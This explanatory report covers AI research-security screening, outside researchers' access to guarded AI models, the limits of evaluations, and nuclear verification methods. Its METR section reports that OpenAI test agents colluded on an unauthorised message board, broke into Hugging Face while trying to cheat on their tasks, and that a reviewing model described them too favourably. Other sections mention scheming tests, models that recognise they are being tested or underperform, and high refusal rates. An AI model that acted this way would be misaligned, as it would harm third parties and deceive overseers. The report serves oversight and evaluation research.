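- In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for a university in Nanjing to invite an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk, then pressed the engineer for details of jet engines. An American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in 2022.
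- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies.
- In 2018 Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that China's armed forces had sent more than 2,500 scientists abroad to study or work since 2007. Some gave as their employer an institute in Zhengzhou that seemed to exist only on paper.

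Different precautions would have helped in each case. Roth already knew his students' nationalities and needed a licence, so vetting them further would have added little. Checking who was behind the invitation might have exposed Xu. Asking Ding about outside jobs would have caught him only if he had answered honestly. Comparing a scientist's earlier papers and posts might have exposed a made-up employer, which a search of the sanctions lists would not have done.

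The three criminal cases, against Roth, Xu and Ding, involved material that its owners meant to keep private, not open papers. It therefore makes sense to check people most carefully before they see such material.

Checks also flag many innocent people, because thieves are rare. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 research partners intend to steal something, that a check flags 80% of them, and that it wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented. The check would flag 16 thieves and 499 innocent people, so

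share of flagged people who are thieves = 16 / (16 + 499) = 3.1%

A project that excludes everyone it flags would then lose about 31 honest colleagues for each thief it stops, and still miss four thieves. It would do better to treat a flag as a reason to ask more questions, or to limit what the person sees until they answer.

### What screening does to collaboration

American and Chinese researchers now write a smaller share of their papers together. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney studied 1.4 million publications spanning 25 years and found that their joint work in AI peaked in 2019, The Wire China reports. MERICS's *AI entanglements*, which counted nearly 37,000 joint European and Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2022, found by contrast that the two sides were becoming more important to each other.

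The timing suggests that American policy played a part, but the pandemic also began soon after the peak. A 2024 study by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues better separated the effect of policy from that of the pandemic. They studied more than 100,000 American life scientists before and after 2018, when the National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers' foreign ties. Scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China became less productive than those who had collaborated with researchers in other foreign countries. Both groups lived through the pandemic, so it cannot easily explain the difference. But the study covers investigations in medicine and biology, and its result may not apply to AI.

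The best-known American effort was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or grants rather than stolen secrets. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted, though many cases were still open. Prosecutors won a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied about Chinese payments. They dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

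The department ended the programme in February 2022. The official in charge, Matthew Olsen, denied that prejudice had driven the prosecutions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful impression that it had. In a survey published in 2023 of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought of leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

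The fear has continued since the programme ended. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should give a talk at a Chinese university. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States still keeps most of the leading Chinese AI researchers already there, but that a larger share of such researchers now seem to stay in China from the start. Screening that drives these researchers away may strengthen China, the country it was meant to hold back.

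### "As open as possible, as closed as necessary"

European officials often sum up their research security policy with the phrase "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Biggs (2026), in *Moving Past a Binary Framework*, traces it to 2016, when the European Union used it in a pilot scheme for research data. Scientists with EU grants had to state which datasets they would share and give reasons for withholding the others.

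The phrase then spread from data to partnerships. Canada's 2019 guidelines applied a version of it to its whole research system, with "secure" in place of "closed". The G7 did the same for international collaboration in 2021. In 2024 the Council of the European Union used the original words in its recommendation on research security, but did not make clear whether they covered only data or also cooperation.

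Biggs, a former American diplomat, thinks the phrase suits data, because each file is either shared or withheld, but would call partnerships "open and secure". Partners who know one another's funders, duties and limits can trust one another with more, so good security can make a project more open. Talk of a trade-off sounds to scientists like a demand to work with fewer foreigners, and it encourages security officials to believe that every restriction makes the country safer.

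CERN's history supports part of this argument, since its strict founding rules made it easier for some countries to join. But Biggs gives no evidence that officials would decide differently if they used other words, and some of the trade-offs are real whatever they are called. A partnership also consists of separate decisions, such as whether a visiting student may use the computer room, and many of these are yes-or-no decisions, just like whether to share a file.

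Checks also cost money. A news report that Biggs cites put the cost to British universities at £11 million a year, and some partnerships with China had closed because of the burden. Small institutes suffer most because they have no specialist staff. Biggs's most useful proposal is to judge research security partly by how many sound partnerships survive it, since an office that counts only the threats it stops has no reason to notice when it also stops sound partnerships.

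### Current limits on AI partnerships

In the United States, the lists and funding rules mostly determine who may take part. The United States and China renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. A 2020 presidential proclamation also denies visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military.

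The EU's 2024 recommendation is not binding, and member states and universities carry out most checks. The European Commission has named AI among the four technologies with the most sensitive and immediate security risks. Its 2023–24 funding rules barred Chinese organisations from EU-funded "innovation actions", which are projects close to the market, but did not bar them from all basic research. Dutch institutes can ask a national contact point for advice about a particular partner.

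China has other limits besides its export catalogue. Rules from 2018 require authors to give publicly funded data to their own institution before sending it to a foreign journal. A 2021 law lets Chinese organisations sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against them. A Chinese institute might therefore be unable to sign a contract promising to apply American sanctions, but it could sign one in which each partner promises to obey its own country's law.

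### Checking the Chinese institute

In the example programme, the American and Dutch institutes could ask five questions about their Chinese partner.

| Question | Where to look | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the institute, or an owner, on a list? | Official lists, searched under its Chinese, English and former names | If it is an SDN, the Americans stop and take legal advice. If it is on the Entity List, they share only open material unless they have a licence. |
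| Who pays for it? | Accounts and grant agreements | A funder with a right to unpublished results must give up that right for this project. |
| Where else do its staff work? | CVs, compared with papers and patents | Someone with an undeclared post must explain it before seeing secret material. |
| Does anyone do military research? | Signed statements, papers and contracts | That person cannot join until the military work ends. |
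| What could its government make it hand over? | National law | The partners share nothing that this government must not see. |

The last question matters even if everyone at the institute is honest. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a scientist cannot promise to disobey it. But the American and Dutch governments can also demand information, so the Chinese institute should ask its partners the same five questions. An American scientist with a current weapons contract could not take part either.

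Suppose 12 people at the Chinese institute want to take part, and the check raises questions about three of them. One also teaches at a university on the Entity List. She can work on the methods paper and the code, because both are meant for publication, but the Americans should ask a lawyer before sending her the 400 secret scenarios. Another left a military university five years ago and said so on the form. He has no current military work, so he can join. The third listed an employer that nobody can trace. The partners should ask for proof that the employer exists, and let this person work only with published material until they have it.

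Several signs would suggest that the partners had drawn a rule too widely:

- It excludes people because of their nationality or birthplace, whatever their job.
- Nobody can name the law that requires it or the harm it prevents.
- It treats every list as a ban on all contact, as the first NeurIPS rule did.
- It keeps people away from material that anyone can download.
- People who fail the check cannot see the reasons or appeal.
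- Honest applicants withdraw before anyone has checked them.

The partners can notice the last sign only if they keep records. Once a year they should count how many people applied, withdrew or failed, and list the reason for each refusal. They should also search the lists again before each transfer of secret material, because a government can add a name at any time. If the Chinese institute were added to the Entity List, the others would have no grounds under the founding rules to suspend it, since they could still lawfully do open work together. An SDN listing would probably force the American institute to stop, and the Dutch and Chinese institutes would then have to decide whether to continue without it.

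## Giving outside researchers access to guarded AI models

A researcher who passes every partner check still cannot study a guarded model unless the company that owns it agrees. The company also decides how much access to give, which limits the claims the researcher can test. For example, anyone with an ordinary account can count a model's false answers, but finding out whether the model had the right answer and withheld it takes deeper access.

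### Six depths of access

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access gives testers full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. The table below divides these levels further and adds visits to the developer's premises.

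| Access | Alignment claims an outsider can test | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | How the released product behaves, with its safeguards on | Little that a customer could not learn |
| Use with safeguards removed | What the model does when its filters fail, and whether its written reasoning matches its actions | Help with an attack, and clues to how the filters work |
| A view of internal workings | Whether the model registers that it is in a test without mentioning it | The model's size and design |
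| Fine-tuning (further training) | Whether a little training brings out a hidden ability or undoes good behaviour | Ways around the safeguards |
| Visits to the developer | What happened in an incident, and how the company trained and tested the model | Trade secrets and security arrangements |
| The weights | Almost any claim about the model itself | The model |

Testers with ordinary customer access can see how the finished product behaves for its users. But the filters around a model can hide its capabilities, and query limits can leave testers with too few responses for sound statistics. Testers who have to wait for the public version also cannot find dangers before release.

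For deeper tests, a company can switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer all requests, including harmful ones. It may also show testers the model's full written reasoning, which helps them tell whether the model was unable to do a task or held back.

Such tests can harm uninvolved people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that models in British safety tests took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. A source told Axios that the testers' systems had internet access and the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

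Access to a model's internal workings can include the probabilities it calculates for each possible next word. Testers who see these probabilities can measure a small change in behaviour with fewer queries than testers who see only the answers. But outsiders can also use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design. A company can limit this risk by letting testers run approved analyses through an interface, without giving them the weights.

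Fine-tuning helps when testers suspect that a model is underperforming. If training on a few examples is enough to make the model succeed, it probably had the ability already. The testers also learn which training defeats the safeguards, and that knowledge would help an attacker.

Outside researchers who visit a company can read internal documents and question staff. Those who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries manage such risks with supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and escorts. These precautions can't protect a model's weights once a copy has left the premises.

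Testers also need information and time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model much more capable than its predecessor might need white-box access.

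### Access that the developer can withdraw

The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and published the results in July 2026. *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (Paris Peace Forum, 2026) reports that access to the most capable models has improved mainly for a few national bodies and approved evaluators. Other independent researchers still rely on arrangements that developers "grant and can withdraw". These researchers depend on the companies they assess for both the models and the evidence about those models.

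The consultation concerned research on AI and hacking, and the published paper has no count of how often companies have withdrawn access. But alignment researchers who study guarded models can lose access in the same way, because they use the same models on the same terms. A researcher who fears this may also soften a criticism without anyone outside noticing.

Some governments are starting to make access compulsory, but mainly for regulators and the evaluators they choose. The European Commission plans a blueprint for access to advanced models, including measures for cases where a provider restricts or withdraws access. It is not yet clear whether independent researchers will benefit.

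Developers also have some control over what testers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) excerpts its contracts with outside assessors, which let assessors publish research if OpenAI approves it in writing and treat the answers of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it checks papers for confidential information and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on a test's result. These terms are reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but a reader cannot tell whether a missing result was withheld to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

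In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent auditors with secure access to non-public information, similar to those who audit a company's finances. They define four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, but their account of current practice is unflattering to their own field.

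### When rival companies test each other

A competitor has the expertise to test a model and a motive to find its faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface that paying customers use, after Anthropic relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models under the same arrangement.

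OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

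Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in any model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

Readers cannot use these results to rank the two companies. In one of OpenAI's tests, for example, people had written the hostile messages while looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the Claude models had an advantage. Some of the apparent differences on another test came from errors by the automatic grader. The exchange was more useful for finding blind spots, since each company saw how its models behaved in situations its own staff had not thought of.

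The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic resembles the one between ATLAS and CMS at CERN, but each company could see less of the other's work. Each tested the behaviour of the other's models but could not look inside them or study models still in development. The companies also share an interest in not alarming customers and regulators.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a new agreement to stress-test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. They are also planning a standards body with Google, which the three companies hope to launch by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would support outside testing before release and accredit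 auditors, though its planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself. Because the body would accredit auditors, the companies would help choose who checks them.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and how far they could trust it.

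OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method, and they looked for ways to cheat. The attackers seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

The outside researchers got better evidence by asking for more records. They started with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection could have made the agents look more single-minded than they were. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether this set was nearly complete, the team picked 100 messages at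 random and tried to trace each to its sender. The team concluded that the agents in its records had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The team also could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. The team could read what the model had done, but could not test an explanation by repeating the episode with one condition changed. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, and both sides agreed to leave out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the safeguards were adequate.

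The records were so long that the team had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read much of them. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and described the agents' conduct too favorably, and could not rule out that it had lied.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the investigation. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR stated that the public report disclosed any other removal important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that some decisions about wording and redaction were influenced by fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its findings.

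METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR's frankness makes the report more credible, and OpenAI deserves credit for showing outsiders material that few companies would share. But readers still cannot examine the records, and the next company to have such an incident could refuse outsiders access. Air accident investigators, by contrast, do not need an airline's invitation. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

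### Classified tests under the order of 2 June 2026

Governments can demand or negotiate access that most researchers cannot get. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order on the testing of advanced AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told several agencies to set up the following arrangements within 60 days:

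- A classified process measures how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

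The order forbids using these arrangements to create a compulsory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if big developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

There are good reasons to keep some of this testing secret. A realistic hacking test may contain software flaws that nobody has fixed, and a test based on intelligence about foreign hackers could reveal how the government learned of their methods. Secrecy also prevents developers from training their models on the test questions. A company may also show a government more if it knows competitors will not read the report.

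Outside researchers need to see a test to find errors in it. Wang and colleagues could find the flaw in R-Judge's scoring only because the records and the scoring rule were public. The NSA also has its own interest in hacking, since it uses weaknesses in foreign computers to gather intelligence. The order sets no standard for what is "appropriate" to share and gives researchers no way to appeal.

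The government could reduce this problem by publishing how it scores the tests, how many tasks they contain and how uncertain the results are, and by releasing old tasks once they become too easy or their flaws are fixed. The case for secrecy is also much weaker outside hacking and weapons. The order covers only hacking ability, so it doesn't justify classifying a test of whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being evaluated.

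### What CAISI still publishes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the US government. It has continued to publish since the June order. On 23 July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and updated it in August. CAISI also reported on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, in July. NIST's list of CAISI news includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, guidance on the statistics of AI tests and a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit.

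CAISI publishes much less about guarded American models. The Paris Peace Forum reports that CAISI has assessed dozens of advanced models, some in classified settings. According to the Congressional Research Service, CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not require it to publish the results.

Outside researchers can check Kimi K3's score in CAISI's (2026) assessment much more easily than they can check the lead of the American models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks about exploiting software flaws. The model's developer planned to release the weights within days, and anyone who has them can repeat that test. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the "most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. CAISI does not name those models, and it tested them with safeguards switched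 off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

### Open-weight models as shared material

An open-weight model solves many of these problems. Researchers in all three countries of the example programme, and anyone who doubts their results, can download the same model, study its internals and train it further. No company can later revoke their access to it.

The best open-weight models are also close behind the best closed models available to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind those closed models on 3 December 2026.

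Other comparisons have found longer delays. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) describes a test from April. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal to GPT-5.2, an American model released in December 2025. The gap may have narrowed since April, but the two comparisons used different tests, so they do not prove it. The UK institute, AISI, tests leading open-weight models separately on hacking, because a gap in general ability is weak evidence of the gap in one dangerous skill.

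How far a finding about an open-weight model applies to a stronger one depends on the kind of finding, even if the delay between the two is short.

A procedure usually transfers well between models. If the three institutes develop a sound way to compare a model's behaviour in test-like and ordinary scenarios, they can use it on any model that answers questions. They need to check, though, that a stronger model is not better at telling the two kinds of scenario apart.

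Proof that something can happen also remains useful. Donnelly and colleagues' tools did not work reliably on their flawed model, so a developer who relies on similar tools should first show that they work on its own model. The flawed model's existence does not show that any guarded model hides its recognition of tests.

Percentages carry over badly, even between two versions from one company, as the figures on test recognition for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed.

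Finding no bad behaviour in a weaker model is weak evidence that a stronger one will behave well. A model that never deceives its testers may be honest, or it may be unable to deceive them. The institutes can learn more by testing several generations of open-weight models to see whether deception appears as the models become more capable, but even a clear trend may not hold for the next model.

### Models that the public never sees

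Raschka's figure compares open-weight models with publicly available models, so the gap to the strongest models is larger. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

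The report relies on insiders, and neither company has announced a policy of permanent secrecy. But METR's investigation shows the concern is realistic. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack harmed another company even though OpenAI never intended to release it.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from people who would misuse it and gives the developer more time to find faults, but it also denies access to most of the outsiders who might find them. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments use public products and information, and they want audits to cover models that companies use only internally.

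Current rules fit such models poorly. The 30-day period in the June order runs up to the day a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners. If the developer never plans such a release, the period never starts, although the developer may still ask the government to assess the model. Under the contract terms OpenAI published, an outside tester would also need written permission to report any of the model's answers.

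Research on open-weight models cannot replace research on guarded models, because the most worrying behaviour may appear first in models that outsiders cannot test. At a minimum, developers could tell a government and an independent auditor that such a model exists, what it can do and how they use it. The public would then know that someone without a stake in the company had reviewed this information, even if the details stayed secret.

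### Access terms for the example programme

The three institutes want to know whether the company's guarded model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They should ask for the access that this claim requires and no more, since every extra form of access gives the company another reason to refuse or to exclude the Chinese institute. They could propose these terms:

1. The institutes study a version of the model that the public can also use. The company keeps that exact version available for a year after they publish.
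2. All three institutes get the same access, with the same filters that ordinary customers have.
3. The company shows the model's full written reasoning to all three institutes or to none.
4. The company runs the institutes' code for analysing internal activity on its own computers, and sends the same scores to all three.
5. The company does not keep the scenarios or train on them.
6. The institutes have at least 20 working days for testing, and more time to repeat tests after they have written a draft.
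7. The company gives 60 days' notice and written reasons before it ends access, unless a government orders it to stop sooner.

Studying a public version lets outsiders repeat the tests and makes publication easier. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts, for example, exempts noncommercial research on generally available versions from its confidentiality rule. But the institutes give up the chance to study unreleased models, and should say so in their papers.

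The scenarios concern ordinary office work, so nobody needs to remove the safeguards. The institutes also do not need to fine-tune the guarded model or hold its weights, because they can run the experiments that require this on an open-weight model. The hardest request to meet is the analysis of the guarded model's internal activity. The institutes would have to trust the company to run their code honestly, unless they could use sealed computation, which lets outsiders confirm what a program did without seeing secret data.

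The promise about the scenarios is necessary because the institutes reveal every question they send. OpenAI already offers some testers an arrangement in which it keeps none of their data. The institutes would have no way to confirm that the company had deleted the data, so they should still write new scenarios for each round.

Outside researchers can more easily check whether the company is giving them a specially well-behaved version of the model. Suppose the model breaks its rules in only 2% of the ordinary-looking scenarios when the institutes test it. One of the outside scientists on the review panel could run 50 of those scenarios through a customer account that the company cannot connect with the programme. The contract would have to allow this. If customers were getting a model that broke its rules 30% of the time, the scientist should see about 15 breaches. The chance of seeing three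 or fewer would be about 1 in 30,000, if the scenarios are independent.

Several signs would show that the institutes' access was too thin for what they wanted to claim:

- They do not know which version of the model answered, or the company changed it partway through.
- The company chose which records they saw, and they have no way to estimate what is missing.
- They claim to know why the model changed its behaviour, but have seen only its answers.
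- They report that the model never does something after a few days of testing.
- They relied on the company's own model to read the records, and no person checked a random sample.
- One institute has to take the others' word for a main finding.
- Nobody outside the programme can repeat even a small part of the tests.

The institutes can respond to most of these by claiming less. If they had seen only the model's answers, they could still report that it broke its rules more often in scenarios that resembled ordinary work, but not that it had recognised the tests, because some other difference between the two versions might have caused the change.

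## Checking a result without seeing the secret behind it

Even with good access terms, the three institutes would depend on the company to tell them which model had answered their questions. British physicists could check the Soviet T-3 result in 1969 by bringing their own laser to Moscow, but nuclear inspectors have a problem more like the institutes', because no country lets foreigners photograph the inside of its warheads. Weapons scientists have therefore looked for ways to answer one agreed question while revealing almost nothing else, and computer scientists have developed similar methods for AI models.

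### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), which banned underground tests above 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to check compliance. The Americans estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) reports that the State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons.

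The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. As *Test ban compliance* describes it, engineers bury a cable in a hole about 50 feet from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it, and how fast this happens shows how powerful the explosion was. But the cable also picks up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, and analyzing the pulse in detail would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The Americans therefore built recorders that did not capture the sensitive part of the signal. A host could also require visitors to put their recorders in metal cages that block stray signals.

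In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union tried out their methods on one explosion at each country's test site. The agreement and its annex ran to 105 pages. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House said the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX.

The Soviet Union had suggested that each country supply the bomb for the other's site, so that the visitors would know how powerful it should be. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb. Without an independent figure for the power of each explosion, they agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's own hole as the true one, which meant they were judging the cable method partly by another cable.

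The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August. According to press reports cited by Lamb, experts expected about 140 kilotons and the American seismic network confirmed this, but two American cable measurements gave higher figures, one above 150 and the other above 160. If the true figure was 140 and the method was as accurate as the State Department claimed, the chance of two such high readings was about 1 in 300. After the second explosion, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, another statement in the Reagan Library (1988) nevertheless said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective.

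The experiment helped the treaty more than it improved the cable's reputation. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, a history of the project. The two countries agreed on a new protocol and ratified the treaty in 1990.

The treaty's protocol also deals with the host's fear that visitors will hide a spying device in their equipment. The visitors bring two identical sets of recording equipment in sealed containers. The host picks one set for the visitors to use and may examine the other in private for up to 30 days. Visitors who tampered with one set would have an even chance of being caught, and if they tampered with both, the host would always be examining a tampered set.

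### A device that shows only a red or green light

Both countries had agreed to reveal the size of an explosion. Confirming that a container holds a real warhead is harder, because the radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals its design. An information barrier is a device or procedure that lets an inspector learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began building a device to check the material in a sealed container without revealing the measurements. It was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had worked together on such research. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) explains how the device works. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container, and a small computer compares them with those of the declared material. The computer shows a green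 light if they match and a red light if they don't, then deletes the measurements.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements* points out that the host must be sure that such a device leaks nothing, while the inspector must be sure that the light reflects a real measurement. The British and Norwegians therefore designed the device jointly and built it from standard parts. An inspector can ask the host to swap any part and take the removed one away to examine. The Vintage electronics project went further and used a type of processor from the 1970s, because chip designers then had no reason to hide a flaw that would undermine future warhead inspections.

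The device did well in the laboratory. In 2009 the partners used it in an exercise with a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt. In 2012 they tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, using it to check whether the proportion of one form of plutonium was above an agreed limit. They later improved its accuracy, but the follow-up paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), still calls it a research tool.

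In an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, secrecy about the surroundings made a good detector much less useful. For security reasons, the hosts would not provide plans of the building or explain how the containers were made. The Norwegian inspectors could not rule out that someone might remove material by another route or fool the detector, so they never settled on a way to use it.

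### The zero-knowledge warhead test

An information barrier still measures the secret and then has to hide it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a test that never records the secret. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Their earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts equal numbers of marbles in the two buckets of each pair, choosing a new number at random for each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If all nine pairs match, he can be fairly confident that the tenth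 does too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot tell what that number was.

The warhead test replaces marbles with neutrons. The detectors are tubes of gel in which passing neutrons leave bubbles that anyone can count. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the procedure:

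1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, for instance by picking one that is mounted on a missile. The host declares that the other items are identical to it.
2. Both sides agree how many bubbles each detector should show at the end, say 1,000.
3. The host supplies the detectors. The inspector picks some for the test and may take the others home to check that they work.
4. The host privately makes neutron images of its warheads from many angles and preloads each detector with the "complement" of the image. If a warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles in one detector, the host preloads that detector with 700.
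5. The inspector names an angle and an energy for the neutrons. The host brings a preloaded set of detectors for each item, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item.
6. The host exposes the items to the neutron beam, while both sides measure its strength.
7. Both sides count the bubbles. If an item matches the reference, every detector shows about 1,000.
8. The inspector has some detectors cleared and tested again, to make sure they really respond to neutrons.

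The two sides can repeat the test at other angles and energies. An honest host reveals nothing, because the inspector sees the same flat image whatever is inside the warhead. The random variation in the counts reveals nothing either. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. A total that averages 1,000 bubbles therefore varies by about √1,000, or 32, whether the warhead contributed 300 of them or 600.

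The inspector can catch a cheating host by choosing at random in step 5. Suppose the host brings one fake and prepares one set of detectors to suit it. With two items, the inspector will pair that set with the real warhead half the time, and the image will not be flat. The host has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected through five such rounds. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. A mismatch also shows how the fake differs from the real warhead, so a host who cheats risks revealing secrets.

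With more items, a cheat's best plan is to make all of them fake except the reference. If there are ten items, the inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of pairing the one genuine set with the reference, in which case the host escapes. Suppose a wrong pairing also passes by luck 10% of the time. The host's chance of escaping in one round is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

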